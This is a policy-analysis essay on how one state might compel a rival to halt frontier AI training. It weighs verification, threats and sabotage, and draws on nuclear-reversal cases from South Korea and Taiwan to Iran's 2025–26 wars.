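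They are right about size, at least for now, but size does not reveal purpose. A can avoid judging B's purpose by demanding that B end every run above a certain size. Inspectors then need to know only how much computing B is doing, though B has to give up large commercial models too. Vaynman and Volpe's objection remains strong against a halt that covers research by agents, because agents use the same chips and models as ordinary customers.

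Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification does not need to be close to perfect. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

That result depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet in the illustration it is only slightly worse than a race. If it is worth −100 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 93 percent sure that its rival has complied. In the inspection example, a clean report makes A 98.8 percent sure that B has complied, which is enough. If inspectors detect only 30 percent of covert work, a clean report makes A 92.4 percent sure, which is just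 short. Verification can be imperfect, but a state that fears being left behind needs to be fairly good at finding hidden sites.

### The circularity objection

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this circular. A state needs to see when its rival crosses a red line in order to threaten sabotage for crossing it. If the state can see that only through inspections, it cannot use the threat to obtain them.

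He suggests that A could escape the circle by threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as other industries, because A already knows where those are. But he considers such threats unprecedented, expects states to resist them as blackmail, and warns that A would have to examine any access it won this way very carefully.

Hendrycks and Khoja think verification can develop from deterrence. States would begin by spying on each other and sabotaging what they find, which they can already do alone. They have little reason to accept inspections now, but might later prefer them to a race in which each side fears a sudden attack. Inspections could then gradually replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals are unlikely to agree to a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

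For large data centres, this is a good answer to Abecassis. Katzke and Futerman's point about size also helps, because A can find these sites by satellite and threaten them before any inspector arrives. A can also threaten to cut the power to a particular building unless B lets inspectors in by Friday, since A can easily tell whether they got in without any special access. What the inspectors find may then lead A to other sites to inspect.

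The objection still holds for sites A doesn't know about. A can't threaten a building it hasn't found, and B could open every known data centre while the work continued in a hidden one. A could threaten B's banks to make B reveal all its sites, but if B said it already had, A couldn't tell whether to lift the threat. An honest B would be in the same position as a dishonest one, because it would have no more sites to reveal.

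## Nuclear programmes that states were pressed to abandon

The closest precedents for demanding that a rival halt an AI project involve nuclear weapons. Since the 1970s the United States, often with allies, has pressed several governments to stop nuclear work already under way. South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, North Korea and Iran had reached different stages when the pressure came, and they responded very differently.

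A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction from under 1 percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent for a weapon. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and states extract it by reprocessing the used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that states don't divert either material to weapons.

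### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions. He ordered a reprocessing plant from France. American officials worked out what he was doing before the plant was built and asked him to cancel it. They threatened to hold back loans for a nuclear power station and warned that Seoul was putting the whole relationship at risk, including the troops who protected South Korea from the North. They announced no deadline. Park cancelled the order in January 1976 and kept the alliance and his civilian power programme.

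The United States could easily confirm that Park had complied, because France never delivered the plant. It was harder to know what South Korean scientists did afterwards. In 2004 their government admitted that some had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000.

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China tested a bomb in 1964, and by 1973 it was running a Canadian-built research reactor well suited to making plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan give up reprocessing, and threatened to end the nuclear cooperation that Taiwan's power stations depended on. Taiwan agreed and dismantled its small reprocessing laboratory, but it kept its scientists and, after a pause, went back to running the reactor.

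The first halt failed because it left Taiwan able to restart the work, which it quietly did in the 1980s. The Americans found out largely because Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and the US government then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor and dismantle a new plutonium facility. Taiwan did both, and this time the halt lasted.

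Both governments relied on the United States for their defence. Bell et al. (2023) name West Germany and Sweden alongside them as countries that Washington coerced or persuaded into abandoning nuclear programmes.

### Libya and North Korea

Libya had wanted a nuclear bomb since the 1970s but had not come close to building one. By 2003 it had bought centrifuges and a weapon design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but most of the equipment was still in boxes. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, shortly before they invaded Iraq. That October, the two governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Gaddafi announced that he would give up the whole programme.

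American aircraft began flying the most sensitive equipment out of Libya the next month, which was very strong evidence of compliance. In return, the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and later restored full diplomatic relations. Libya faced no public deadline.

Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme. But Martin Indyk, who had taken part in secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, later wrote that Libyan envoys had offered to give up such weapons in 1999. Gaddafi wanted foreign investment in his oil industry, and he had spent a great deal on the programme for little result. The threat of force may have hurried a decision he was already inclined to make.

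North Korea was harder to coerce. By 1994 American intelligence thought the country might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and that spring North Korea unloaded a reactor whose used fuel contained enough plutonium for several more. The United States prepared to seek UN sanctions and considered bombing the site at Yongbyon. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so an attack might have started a terrible war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer to freeze the programme, which the two governments turned into an agreement in October.

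Under this Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium work and agreed to dismantle the facilities eventually. In return, it would receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less useful for weapons. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze there for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment elsewhere, and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor within months, and tested a bomb in 2006.

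The freeze was worth having because it kept North Korea from making plutonium for eight years. But the reactor and the stored fuel made it easy to resume, much as a saved model would for B. Inspectors at Yongbyon could see that work had stopped there, but not what was happening elsewhere, such as at the second site. Inspectors of idle data centres would face the same kind of problem.

### Iran's suspension and the 2015 agreement

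Several governments have demanded that Iran halt its nuclear work, each on different terms, so Iran offers the best chance to compare such demands. Iranian exiles revealed an unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In September 2003 the IAEA's board gave Iran until 31 October to account for its past work, and called on it to suspend enrichment. The board could refer Iran to the UN Security Council if it refused, and American troops had just occupied neighbouring Iraq.

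Ten days before the deadline, Iran told the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and allow closer inspection. It had only a small number of test centrifuges to switch off. It called the suspension voluntary and temporary, and the Europeans promised talks and easier access to modern technology. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran ended an organised weapons programme in 2003, according to *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report carried by Castanet. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that international pressure was probably the main reason Iran ended it.

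The suspension at the plant that prepared uranium for enrichment lasted less than two years. In August 2005 the Europeans offered Iran trade and nuclear fuel if it would give up making its own fuel for the long term. Iran rejected the offer, restarted the plant, and resumed enrichment early in 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December, and American and Israeli hackers later damaged about a thousand centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm. Iran nevertheless had about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013, though not all were running.

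By then the demand on Iran had shrunk. In an interim deal that November, Iran stopped expanding its programme and diluted or converted its most enriched uranium in return for limited sanctions relief. The negotiators then missed several deadlines for a full agreement. Nobody attacked Iran when those deadlines passed, partly because it was no longer gaining from delay.

The full agreement of July 2015 let Iran keep enriching uranium, but only to 3.67 percent, with about 5,000 centrifuges and a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. The main sanctions ended in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. American officials estimated that the deal had lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year.

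Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), a study of American efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that broad international sanctions led Iran to accept these limits after two decades of unilateral American pressure had failed. Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) gives more credit to the inducements and to the election of President Hassan Rouhani, which created an opening. These explanations are compatible, because sanctions relief can only be an inducement if sanctions are already in place.

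President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. He objected that some limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and withdrawal from Syria. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them one by one. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent.

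### The 2025 deadline and two wars

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader to propose new talks, and gave him two months to make a deal. The talks began in April. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium to the old limit of 3.67 percent, then announced the next day that it must stop enriching altogether. Iran refused, and its stockpile kept growing during the talks.

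On 12 June the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day. Trump had given Iran a sixty-day deadline, and he noted that the attack began on day sixty-one. The United States and Iran had planned another round of talks for that Sunday. American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to the Persian text of its November 2026 report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

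The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's known enrichment plants and ended inspections that had taken place almost daily at some sites. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

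Iran agreed in Cairo that September to a procedure for bringing inspectors back, and let them into some undamaged sites. Later that month, UN sanctions on Iran came back into force. Britain, France and Germany had started the process of restoring them in August because Iran had not resumed full cooperation, talked directly to the United States or accounted for its uranium. Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement and declared it over on 20 November.

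Talks resumed in February 2026. On 17 February Iran's foreign minister said in Geneva that the two sides had agreed on principles and would begin drafting a text (KBS World's *US, Iran Agree on Basic Principles for Nuclear Talks*). Eleven days later, the United States and Israel attacked again, this time hitting government and infrastructure targets as well as military ones. A two-week ceasefire and failed talks in Pakistan followed (HNGN's *US and Iran reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire*, 2026). Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a vital global oil route, had largely stopped, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports to press Iran to reopen the strait.

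Iran therefore had something to trade besides its nuclear work. On 17 June Trump signed an initial deal under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell its oil freely, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported. The United States waived its sanctions but did not permanently end them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In earlier rounds, the United States had sought a halt to enrichment for at least 20 years. Mediafax's *SUA și Iranul au ajuns la un acord de principiu*, relaying The New York Times, reported in May that the enrichment question would be left to later negotiations.

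A joint committee then set a target of 60 days for a final agreement. Iran's foreign minister said the limits on oil exports were gone and some frozen money was available again (Slovenske novice's *Dosežen veliki dogovor o Hormuški ožini*, citing CNN). Iran thus received much of its reward before inspectors could confirm anything about the uranium, the reverse of the 2015 sequence.

There was still no final agreement in mid-November. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Business Times, says that negotiations to restrain Iran's nuclear activities "never got off the ground". On 12 November Trump suggested that the United States didn't need a deal. The next day, the IAEA reported that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps ten bombs if Iran enriched it further,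 or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. It therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some, though this is not evidence that Iran did.

The inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September, but none of the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month, for the first time in 20 years.

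The attacks worked much better as brute force than as compellence. They set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and this did not require Iran's consent. But only Iran could account for the uranium and let inspectors back in, and after two wars it had done neither.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Stage reached | Demand | Threat | Deadline | Way out | Proof | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
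| South Korea, 1975–76 | Plant ordered | Cancel the plant | Loss of loans and perhaps of protection | None public | Alliance and civilian power continue | France never delivered the plant | Order cancelled, with small experiments later |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 | Reactor and small laboratory | End reprocessing | Loss of nuclear cooperation | None public | Power stations continue | Inspections | Stopped, then restarted |
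| Taiwan, 1988 | Reactor and unfinished plutonium facility | Close both | Loss of American support | None public | Power stations continue | Closed reactor, inspections | Lasting halt |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges mostly in boxes | Give up everything | Sanctions and implied force | None public | Trade and normal relations | Equipment flown abroad | Programme ended |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs | Freeze, then dismantle | UN sanctions and possible strikes | None public | Oil and two reactors | Inspectors at the known site | Eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
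| Iran, 2003–05 | Test centrifuges | Suspend enrichment | Referral to the Security Council | 31 October 2003 | Talks and technology | Inspections | Suspended for about two years |
| Iran, 2013–15 | About 19,000 centrifuges | Accept limits | Sanctions and implied force | Several, all missed | Limited enrichment and sanctions relief | Close, continuous inspection | Limits held until a year after the US withdrew |
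| Iran, 2025–26 | Uranium enriched to 60 percent | End enrichment, later dilute the stockpile | Air strikes, sanctions and a blockade | 60 days in 2025, with a 60-day target for talks in 2026 | Oil sales and waived sanctions, from June 2026 | None at the bombed sites | Plants damaged, no verified halt by November 2026 |

Larger threats didn't bring more compliance. South Korea faced no military threat from the United States and gave in within months, whereas Iran went through two bombing campaigns without agreeing to a lasting halt. This is partly because governments tend to save bombing for rivals that have already refused everything else. The contrast still counts against the idea that A could get a halt simply by threatening something worse.

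Dependence on the coercer fits the cases better. Iran had also explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when the Shah ruled it as an American client. Miller finds that a credible threat of American sanctions helped persuade the Shah to scale back. After the 1979 revolution, Iran no longer depended on the United States, and similar threats failed for two decades. The two governments differed in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dependence.

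Pressure also seems to work better when a programme is at an early stage. South Korea had nothing to dismantle, Libya had not begun enriching, and Iran in 2003 had only a test plant to suspend. But Taiwan gave up a working reactor in 1988, so pressure can succeed later too. The two most dependent governments were also pressed fairly early, so it is difficult to say whether dependence or the early stage mattered more.

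Inducements were prominent in the agreements with Libya, North Korea and Iran, but the North Korean case showed that they did not guarantee a lasting result. The target's own aims may have mattered most in Libya, where Gaddafi had come to value trade more than an expensive programme that was going badly. A rival whose priorities had changed in a similar way might accept an offer that it would have rejected ten years earlier, but A can't count on that happening before its deadline.

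There are too few cases to separate these causes cleanly, but Iran's choices show a pattern. It accepted a complete but temporary suspension of enrichment, and later accepted lasting but partial limits. It refused to end enrichment completely and permanently in 2005, after 2018 and again in 2025. This suggests that B is more likely to agree to a pause or a partial cap than to give up frontier AI training for good.

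### Research on nuclear reversal

Statistical studies cover more programmes but measure each one more crudely. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, combined data on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and studied South Korea and Taiwan closely. His book adds case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran. He expects sanctions to work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection.

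Once a programme had begun, sanctions stopped it in only 3 of 22 cases, about 14 percent. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), calls this record dismal but explains why it understates what sanctions achieve. Laws that Congress passed in the 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible, so governments with a lot to lose mostly did not start programmes after that. Nearly a dozen countries began one between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from around 2014. The governments that went ahead anyway had already decided that a bomb was worth the sanctions, which is the same selection effect as in the earlier worked example.

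Miller's argument also implies that sanctions can stop a running programme if the government didn't expect them, or if they hurt more than it expected. South Korea and Taiwan had started before the American laws existed, so the pressure came as a surprise. Iran may have expected American sanctions but not such broad international ones. B might resemble South Korea, because the companies that build frontier AI started before anyone had credibly threatened to stop them.

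Other reviewers questioned how much credit American sanctions deserve. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main exporters of nuclear technology also began to restrict sales in the mid-1970s, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the restrictions. Fuhrmann made a similar point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. Miller replied that dependence on the United States still made states less likely to seek a bomb when he accounted for treaty membership, and that the treaty alone had achieved little before 1976.

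Mehta studied every state that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity, coding the rewards and punishments each faced over time, and compared India, Iran and North Korea in detail. She found that states are most likely to give up a programme when the United States and others both offer rewards, including ones that let leaders save face, and threaten punishment, while military force remains possible. A change of leader can also make this more likely.

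*Deproliferation Dynamics*, her earlier doctoral thesis, gave less support to punishment. Using data from 1945 to 2007, it found that political and military rewards made reversal more likely, while sanctions and force might make it less likely. The states that most want a bomb tend to be the ones threatened, so selection may again explain part of this result. The thesis also counted nearly three times as many states that had stopped nuclear weapons activity as had kept their programmes. Many of those that stopped had only explored the idea, so the count is less encouraging for A than it sounds.

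A reviewer for Air University Press notes that *Delaying Doomsday* records sanctions as either present or absent, so freezing a few officials' bank accounts counts the same as cutting off a whole industry. The reviewer also asked whether threats of force had led some governments to want a bomb in the first place.

Miller thinks inducements work less well than sanctions, which seems to contradict Mehta. Andrew Coe, another of Miller's reviewers, suggests that the two views can be reconciled because France and Pakistan expected to receive what Washington offered whether or not they stopped, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. Likewise, any residual value that B would keep after refusing gives B no reason to stop.

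Petrovics (2018) used data from 1945 to 2012 to examine how different policies were associated with changes in enrichment facilities the following year. Where a state faced military force, the odds that its facilities would shrink were 2.7 times as high as otherwise, but the odds that they would grow were 3.4 times as high. With diplomatic engagement, the odds were 9.2 times as high for shrinking and 4.7 times as high for growth. Compellent threats had no detectable effect in either direction. These are only associations, and they may overstate the effect of diplomacy because governments probably choose to talk to states that are already willing to compromise. They do suggest that force can lead a state to expand its facilities as well as reduce them.

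Mattiacci and Jones found that nuclear latency, the technical ability to build a bomb, makes a state more likely to seek one but also more likely to abandon the effort, apparently because it could easily restart. This supports the earlier suggestion that an easily reversed pause is easier to obtain. But such a pause is also easier to end, as North Korea showed.

### What later governments may have learned

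In 2011, eight years after Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme, an uprising began in Libya. NATO aircraft attacked his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels captured and killed him that October. The intervention was a response to the uprising and had nothing to do with weapons. The 2003 deal did not include a promise to keep Gaddafi in power. Even if he had kept the programme, it might not have produced a bomb by 2011.

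Other governments could conclude that Libya had made itself vulnerable by giving up its nuclear programme in 2003. In March 2011 a North Korean official said the bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. When Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang angrily rejected the comparison. These statements also suited North Korea, which had tested its first bomb five years before Gaddafi fell and had other reasons to keep its weapons. Libya's fate can't explain why the country wanted a bomb, but it probably made North Korean leaders harder to persuade to disarm.

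Miller (2019) argues that the United States punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they had limited their programmes, and that this weakens later threats of sanctions, as the assurance dilemma would predict.

The broken Iran agreement seems more relevant to AI than Libya does. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals, so neither has much reason to fear an invasion after it stops a training run, but both have reason to fear that a promise will end with the government that made it. Elizabeth Saunders, introducing the roundtable on Miller's book, saw Trump's withdrawal from the agreement as evidence of how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by the other political party. If A is the United States, B might ask for payment in advance, benefits that no later president could take back, or a halt short enough to end before the next election. China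 may be more consistent, but its promises are no easier to enforce.

The attacks on Iran since 2025 may have done further damage, because they twice came during talks. In its recent letters to the IAEA, Iran says it can't discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran also has reasons to hide its uranium, so the threats may be partly an excuse. But even an honest government would worry that telling inspectors where its uranium is might reveal the location to attackers.

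The State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran replied that such a reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had to reassure Tehran that his staff would protect its secrets. Rewards for whistleblowers may be among the best ways to find a hidden AI project, but A should probably keep them clearly separate from any inspections B has agreed to.

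### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Neither of the leading AI powers depends on the other as South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States. American troops defended South Korea, so Washington could press it without using force, by threatening to withdraw them. The United States and China trade heavily, and each could hurt the other's AI industry, but neither protects the other from invasion. On Miller's findings, B is therefore closer to Iran after 1979 than to South Korea or Taiwan. A might then need a broad coalition, as the United States did against Iran before 2015, and few countries would want to join one against either power.

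Coalition sanctions are also slow. More than eight years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the 2015 nuclear agreement. A had at most 12 weeks in the earlier deadline example.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh fissile material. Before the bombing, the IAEA could estimate Iran's highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and in 2015 Iran could prove that it had given up most of its enriched uranium by shipping it abroad. B can't do this with a trained model, because sending one copy abroad doesn't remove the others. The closest equivalent would be to ship chips abroad.

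Nuclear and AI inspectors also need an unbroken record. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium* explains that once inspectors can no longer follow the material, they can't be confident about where it went, which the IAEA calls a loss of continuity of knowledge. The problem would be worse for AI. Iran would have to move heavy containers to hide its uranium, and satellites might see the trucks, but B could copy a model onto a portable drive during an afternoon's gap in monitoring.

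Nuclear negotiators could also separate civilian from military work fairly well. South Korea gave up reprocessing and still built a large nuclear power industry, and the 2015 agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has no obvious civilian use. A larger AI training run usually has one, so B would give up more by ending it than Iran did by accepting a lower enrichment level.

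The Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that inducements to forgo enrichment and reprocessing are promising for newcomers to nuclear power, such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but unlikely to work on mature civil programmes, such as Japan's or South Korea's. By that standard, the AI industries in the United States and China are already mature. A payment large enough to change Jordan's plans would do little to sway companies that expect their next models to earn billions.

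The United States did not halt its own nuclear programme in return in any of these cases. It already had thousands of warheads, and the governments it was pressing did not expect it to disarm. Two AI powers would be racing for something that neither yet has, so B is much more likely to insist on a matching halt. The nuclear cases provide little evidence about whether such an exchange would work.

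The targets were also much weaker than the United States. Even so, fear of a war in Korea restrained Washington in 1994, and the disruption of the world's oil supply gave Iran leverage in 2026. The United States or China could retaliate far more severely than North Korea or Iran could, so A would have even more reason to hesitate before carrying out its threat.

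## What a rival may do instead of stopping

A government told to halt a project can do more than obey or openly refuse. Taiwan, for instance, dismantled its nuclear reprocessing laboratory but quietly returned to the work years later. A rival has four main alternatives to complying, which it can combine. It can carry on in the belief that the other side is bluffing, try to finish before the other side acts, hide or protect the work, or threaten to retaliate.

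The earlier model of B's choice helps compare the alternatives to stopping. In its main example, A has an 80 percent chance of acting and its sabotage has a 50 percent chance of working. Suppose A threatens a punishment of 75, slightly more than the 68.75 needed to make B comply. Carrying on then has an expected payoff of −5, so B should comply. An alternative is worth trying if it changes these numbers enough that B expects to do better than by complying.

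### Calling the bluff

If the punishment is 75, B does better to continue if it thinks A is less than 76 percent likely to carry it out. A threat that is only just large enough can therefore fail if B slightly underestimates A's resolve.

B could easily make that mistake. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so American leaders might wrongly dismiss a serious one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. B may also doubt that A's evidence is good enough to act on. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war.

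Once the deadline has passed, A gains little by repeating the threat. Delaney suggests that a state can show it is serious by escalating gradually. But a bluffing government might also take a small, easy step and hope it is enough. The step is more convincing if A has to sacrifice something to take it, or if it shows that A can reach the project. If A is bluffing, it should offer a better deal before the deadline, because the same offer afterwards would look like a retreat.

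Some threats need no reinforcement because, as Mueller observes, carrying out a threat is sometimes in the threatener's own interest once the rival has acted. A's threat would be like this if its leaders thought B's project endangered A's survival, but B would have to know that they thought so.

### Racing to finish

Suppose B can spend another 5 to speed up its project, which gives it a 30 percent chance of finishing before A acts. If A could no longer attack or punish B once B finished, B's expected payoff from carrying on would rise from −5 to 20, and racing would be better than complying.

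But a rushed project might cause an accident. Suppose B's payoff would be −100 after an accident, instead of 100. If a finished project had more than about a 14 percent chance of an accident, B would again do better to comply. A could therefore try to persuade B's scientists that the rushed version was dangerous.

The case for racing also assumes that there is a definite point at which the race is won. Mazarr's worry that a state could reach superintelligence in time to block an attack depends on this assumption, but he also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to turn them into products. If he is right, a few weeks of extra speed would give B a somewhat better model and little protection from A.

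Leaders' beliefs about this may matter more than who is right. Mueller advises a state leading the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI, because a frightened rival might attack. The same fear could make B race. But AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims, which attract investors. The newsletter Import AI describes a related dilemma for people who advise governments. They must either explain how powerful AI could become or stay mostly quiet to avoid encouraging an attack.

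If A sees B speeding up, A can try to slow B's run or attack earlier than planned. An earlier attack gives B less time, but B will rush even more if it expects one. A matching halt by A would address B's reason for racing, because B would no longer fear that A would get there first.

Some rivals may not want to race. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work through espionage, and then put the technology to better use. A government with this plan would lose less by pausing its own frontier training, so it might be the easiest kind of rival to stop. But the halt would achieve little unless A protected its own models from theft. Delaney doubts that copying would always work, since a country with fewer chips might not be able to compete even with the same models.

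### Hiding and protecting the work

If stronger defences or a secret site cut the chance that sabotage works from 50 to 20 percent, B's expected payoff from carrying on is 19 before the cost of protection, so B should be willing to spend up to 19 on it. Hiding the work also lets B claim to have complied, although A may detect the work.

Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad, is the usual historical test of whether force stops a project or redirects it. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. Israel had pressed Iraq's European suppliers to withdraw but issued no ultimatum to Iraq, so the raid was brute force. The case can still show what a government may do after losing a project.

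In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources, including the accounts of scientists who worked on the programme. She found that Iraq had been interested in a nuclear option before the raid but started a dedicated weapons programme only in response to it. Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on the programme, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. This route to a bomb was slower and more difficult, and Iraq managed it badly, but Braut-Hegghammer concluded that by 1991 the country was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. She thought the raid had delayed Iraq technically but increased the long-term danger.

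Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor give more weight to the delay it caused. Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. Later that year Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, thanked David Ivry, who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid, for making that war easier. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, argued in 2011 that Saddam had wanted a bomb before the raid, hoping it would let him fight a conventional war against Israel without risking a nuclear attack. On this view, the raid may have hastened a weapons programme that he would have started anyway.

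Both sides can accept that the raid made Iraq's route to a bomb harder. They disagree about how soon Iraq could have got plutonium from Osirak. Iraq would have struggled to make enough plutonium without the French technicians and IAEA inspectors at the site noticing, which supports Braut-Hegghammer's view. But Iraq might have expelled them once the reactor was running, and nobody can now find out whether it would have.

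Luck also helped make the delay useful. Saddam invaded Kuwait for other reasons, and the war that followed brought inspectors who found and dismantled the secret programme. Without that war, Iraq might have finished a bomb in the 1990s. By contrast, nobody has found evidence that Syria started again after Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011, so this case doesn't show that force usually works either.

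After an attack, B could probably redirect its project faster than Iraq did. Iraq had to build plants for a different technology, whereas B would have saved copies of its model and might have chips at other sites. A would gain months, compared with the years Israel gained. That could be enough if A used the time to agree a halt with B, but the attack might make B less willing to talk.

A can reduce this danger by telling B, at the time of the attack, what would prevent another. It could also try to block B's supply of new chips, which a secret project would need as much as an open one. If the damaged site stays inactive, A should not assume that B has given up. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared nuclear site through the 1980s without discovering the secret programme.

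### Threatening retaliation

B can also make A less willing to act. If B's threat to retaliate lowers the chance that A carries out its own threat from 80 to 60 percent, B's expected payoff from continuing is 20, before subtracting its losses from retaliating. B would have to retaliate 60 percent of the time, so its threat is worth making only if B would lose less than about 33 each time it retaliated.

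B's threat to retaliate in kind may not deter A much. Mueller points out that a state losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own project in return for damage to the leader's. B may therefore have to threaten targets outside the AI industry. Attacks on those targets would hurt A more, but A may doubt that B would carry them out.

Nuclear weapons solve part of this problem, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese arsenals would do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. He is equally sure that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though neither side knows exactly where the threshold is. A would probably stay well below it, so B's threat to retaliate is weakest against the sabotage A is most likely to use.

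B also has to know whom to punish. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China inflamed American unrest about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to work out who was responsible quickly enough to respond. A halt demand normally requires A to identify itself, which would remove this difficulty for B and expose A to retaliation.

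If B threatens to retaliate, A can limit its attack to the project and avoid casualties, which makes it easier for B's leaders not to respond. A can also protect its own data centres first, although B may take that as preparation for an attack. If A's leaders think the risk of war is worse than the project, they should drop the threat and bargain. Mueller warns governments against secret attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation.

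### How likely an attack is

B's choice among these responses depends heavily on whether A would really attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) drew on the theory of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later. They developed a framework of variables that affect the pressure to start such a war and used it to examine three AGI scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that an attack is more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one.

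A, the state demanding the halt, might already have AGI and want to keep B from getting it, though people usually imagine A as a frightened state that is falling behind. A would then know what the technology could do, which might make it readier to act. B would have more reason to resist, because complying could leave it permanently behind.

Attacks on data centres came to seem less hypothetical in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The bombing shows that a government at war may treat commercial computing as a military target. It is much weaker evidence about peacetime threats meant to halt an AI project. Iran was already at war, Amazon's data centres serve many kinds of customers, and the buildings were outside the United States, whereas A would be threatening a nuclear-armed rival's own territory.

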